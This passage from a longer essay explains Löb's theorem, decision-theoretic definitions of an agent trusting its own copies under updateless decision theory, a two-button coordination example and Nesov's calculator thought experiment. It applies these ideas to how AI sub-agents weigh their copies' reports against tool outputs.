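They add that a track record covers only systems that already exist. The millionth successor may work on principles the original agent could not understand. The original agent would have to rely on a general argument that each system builds only safe successors, which is the kind of argument Löb's theorem obstructs.

The reply works for the case it describes if proof is the only way to get such confidence. It has little bearing on an agent that asks a copy about Marrowby's boundaries, where 95% accuracy may be enough and the agent can judge from past reports whether the copy achieves it. Even work on self-improvement does not always aim for proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the Löbian obstacle as a limit, but replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

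### What the theorem does not forbid

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent agent from proving, for statements in general, that whatever an equally strong copy proves is true. The agent can still do any of the following:

- check a proof that the copy supplies and accept its conclusion;
- prove things about a weaker reasoner. For example, ZFC, the standard set theory, can prove that any finite selection of its own axioms is consistent;
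- add an axiom stating that its old system is sound. It can then trust copies that use the old system, though not copies that have the new axiom too;
- believe on good evidence, without complete certainty, that the copy is right.

The theorem applies equally to the agent's own proofs, since the agent cannot prove that its own system is sound. It therefore does not show that the copy is unreliable, and it gives the agent no reason to prefer its own reasoning to the copy's. In the notebook and imitation problems, the only difference is that the agent sees a conclusion without the steps that led to it.

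### Trust as not wanting to modify a copy

Demski and colleagues define trust through decisions instead of proofs. They use the term "agent-moment" for an agent at the time of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The definition is relative to a particular set of possible modifications, so an agent might trust a copy simply because none of those modifications would help.

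Their theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows UDT does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying just loses it $10. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an agent that follows UDT pays.

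One version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses only the act for the present observation. Another, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, which specifies what to do after every possible observation.

Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself. For every such policy, another produces the same outward behaviour without the modification. They assume the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, so the two policies are worth the same. They acknowledge that the result is not very satisfying, because a single calculation chooses everything and there is no separate later decision for the agent to trust.

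The corresponding theorem for UDT 1.0 needs the further coordination assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, each act in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Demski and colleagues call this "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

A longer theorem comes closer to Vingean reflection. In it, the agent knows what rule it will use later but not which act the rule will select. The theorem still needs two strong assumptions: a modification can change only one later act, and the agent must know the value of its later choice before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare the second to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

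*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of notes that builds on this work, relaxes the last requirement. If the agent's estimate is wrong by some amount, modifying itself can look better by at most that amount. Under further assumptions, the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

This kind of trust doesn't make a copy's reports accurate. An agent may have no wish to change a copy and still know that the copy often misreads tables.

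### Two buttons

Demski and colleagues use an example to show why UDT 1.0 needs an assumption about coordination. Someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second time and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It remembers these rules throughout.

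Suppose the agent chooses one act at a time and gives a probability of q that its other instance presses green, whichever button it presses itself. Then, in dollars,

value of green = 10q

value of red = 5(1 − q)

Pressing green is better only if q is above one third. If q is 20%, green has an expected payoff of $2 and red $4, so the agent presses red. If the other instance reasons the same way, they earn $5. Each was right to expect the other to press red, and neither could have earned more by changing only its own press.

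An agent that chooses a whole policy has four options.

| First press | Second press | Payment |
| :- | :- | -: |
| Green | Green | $10 |
| Red | Red | $5 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
| Red | Green | $0 |

It picks the first row. It doesn't need to predict the other instance, because the policy covers both presses.

The trouble arises only because the agent learns that it is choosing for the second time, which makes the two situations different. If they looked identical, one choice would determine both presses, and UDT 1.0 would press green every time. A message that begins "You are sub-agent 2" could therefore be enough to split one shared decision into two. Language models' outputs are also partly random, so even forks with identical contexts may press different buttons. A scaffold can avoid the problem by giving every copy the same policy in advance.

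### A calculator that could have shown something else

In 2011, Vladimir Nesov used a thought experiment to ask whether reading a result from a device gives the same kind of knowledge as working it out. On a test, you have to say whether Q is even, where Q is a formula too complicated to work out by hand. At first, you think odd and even are equally likely. You then use an old calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes errors at random. It shows "even", so you write "even" on the test sheet.

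An all-powerful and trustworthy being then asks you about the case in which the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula. In that case, it will write whatever answer you choose on the test sheet, ignoring what you would have written. Should you choose "even"?

The argument for "even" is that Q is the same number in both cases, whatever the display shows, and you are 99% sure that it is even.

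An updateless agent would answer "odd". Suppose 10,000 people took such a test, each with a different formula.

| | Calculator shows "even" | Calculator shows "odd" |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Q is even | 4,950 | 50 |
| Q is odd | 50 | 4,950 |

Your instruction takes effect only where the calculator shows "odd", and Q is odd in 4,950 of those 5,000 cases, so writing "even" there would get 99% of the answers wrong. On this analysis, seeing "even" on the calculator tells you how to bet only in the cases where it showed "even". Nesov accepts that this leaves something out, since in an obvious sense people do know the answer once they have looked at the display.

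One reply was to work out the answer with pen and paper. That sets aside the condition that Q is too hard, but it is good advice for an agent that can follow it. Another reply drew on Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals, in which one imagines changing a single thing. If someone simply sets the display to "odd", it no longer depends on Q and provides no information about it. That leaves only your original evidence, which favours "even". But Nesov asks about all the possible situations in which the calculator shows "odd", and in those the display does depend on Q. The two answers seem to come from different readings of the question.

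The example suggests one way in which a tool return differs from the agent's own reasoning. If you had derived that Q is even, the derivation would be just as valid whatever the calculator showed, but a calculator reading gives you a reason to believe "even" only where the display shows "even". A variant from the discussion weakens this contrast. In the actual case you use a method that fails once in a trillion uses, and in the imagined case you have only a calculator that is wrong one time in ten and shows the opposite answer. The updateless analysis still follows the bad calculator in the imagined case. The same would be true if your method in the actual case were a proof, since you might have made a mistake in it, but only if you keep counting possibilities in which your proof is wrong, as a careful agent probably should.

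None of this affects ordinary decisions, in which a 99% reliable reading supports 99% confidence whether or not the agent could have derived the answer. It also does not apply when two copies actually get different readings. If one calculator shows "even" and another, equally reliable and with independent errors, shows "odd", both readings are evidence about the same Q, and they cancel out.

### Sharing a decision and believing a report

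To coordinate with a copy, an agent needs to know how the copy's choice is related to its own, while believing the copy's report requires knowing how the report is related to the facts. A copy can therefore be excellent for coordination but useless as a source of information, or the reverse.

Suppose the agent in the button example thinks its other instance will match its choice 90% of the time, whichever button it presses. Green then has an expected value of $9 and red $4.50, so even an agent that chooses one act at a time will press green. But the same similarity makes a copy's agreement weak evidence that an answer is right, because copies can make the same mistake, as when every copy divides Marrowby's total growth by ten.

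Unlike a copy, an interpreter shares none of the agent's decisions, but its result for the tenth root is still better evidence than a copy's estimate.
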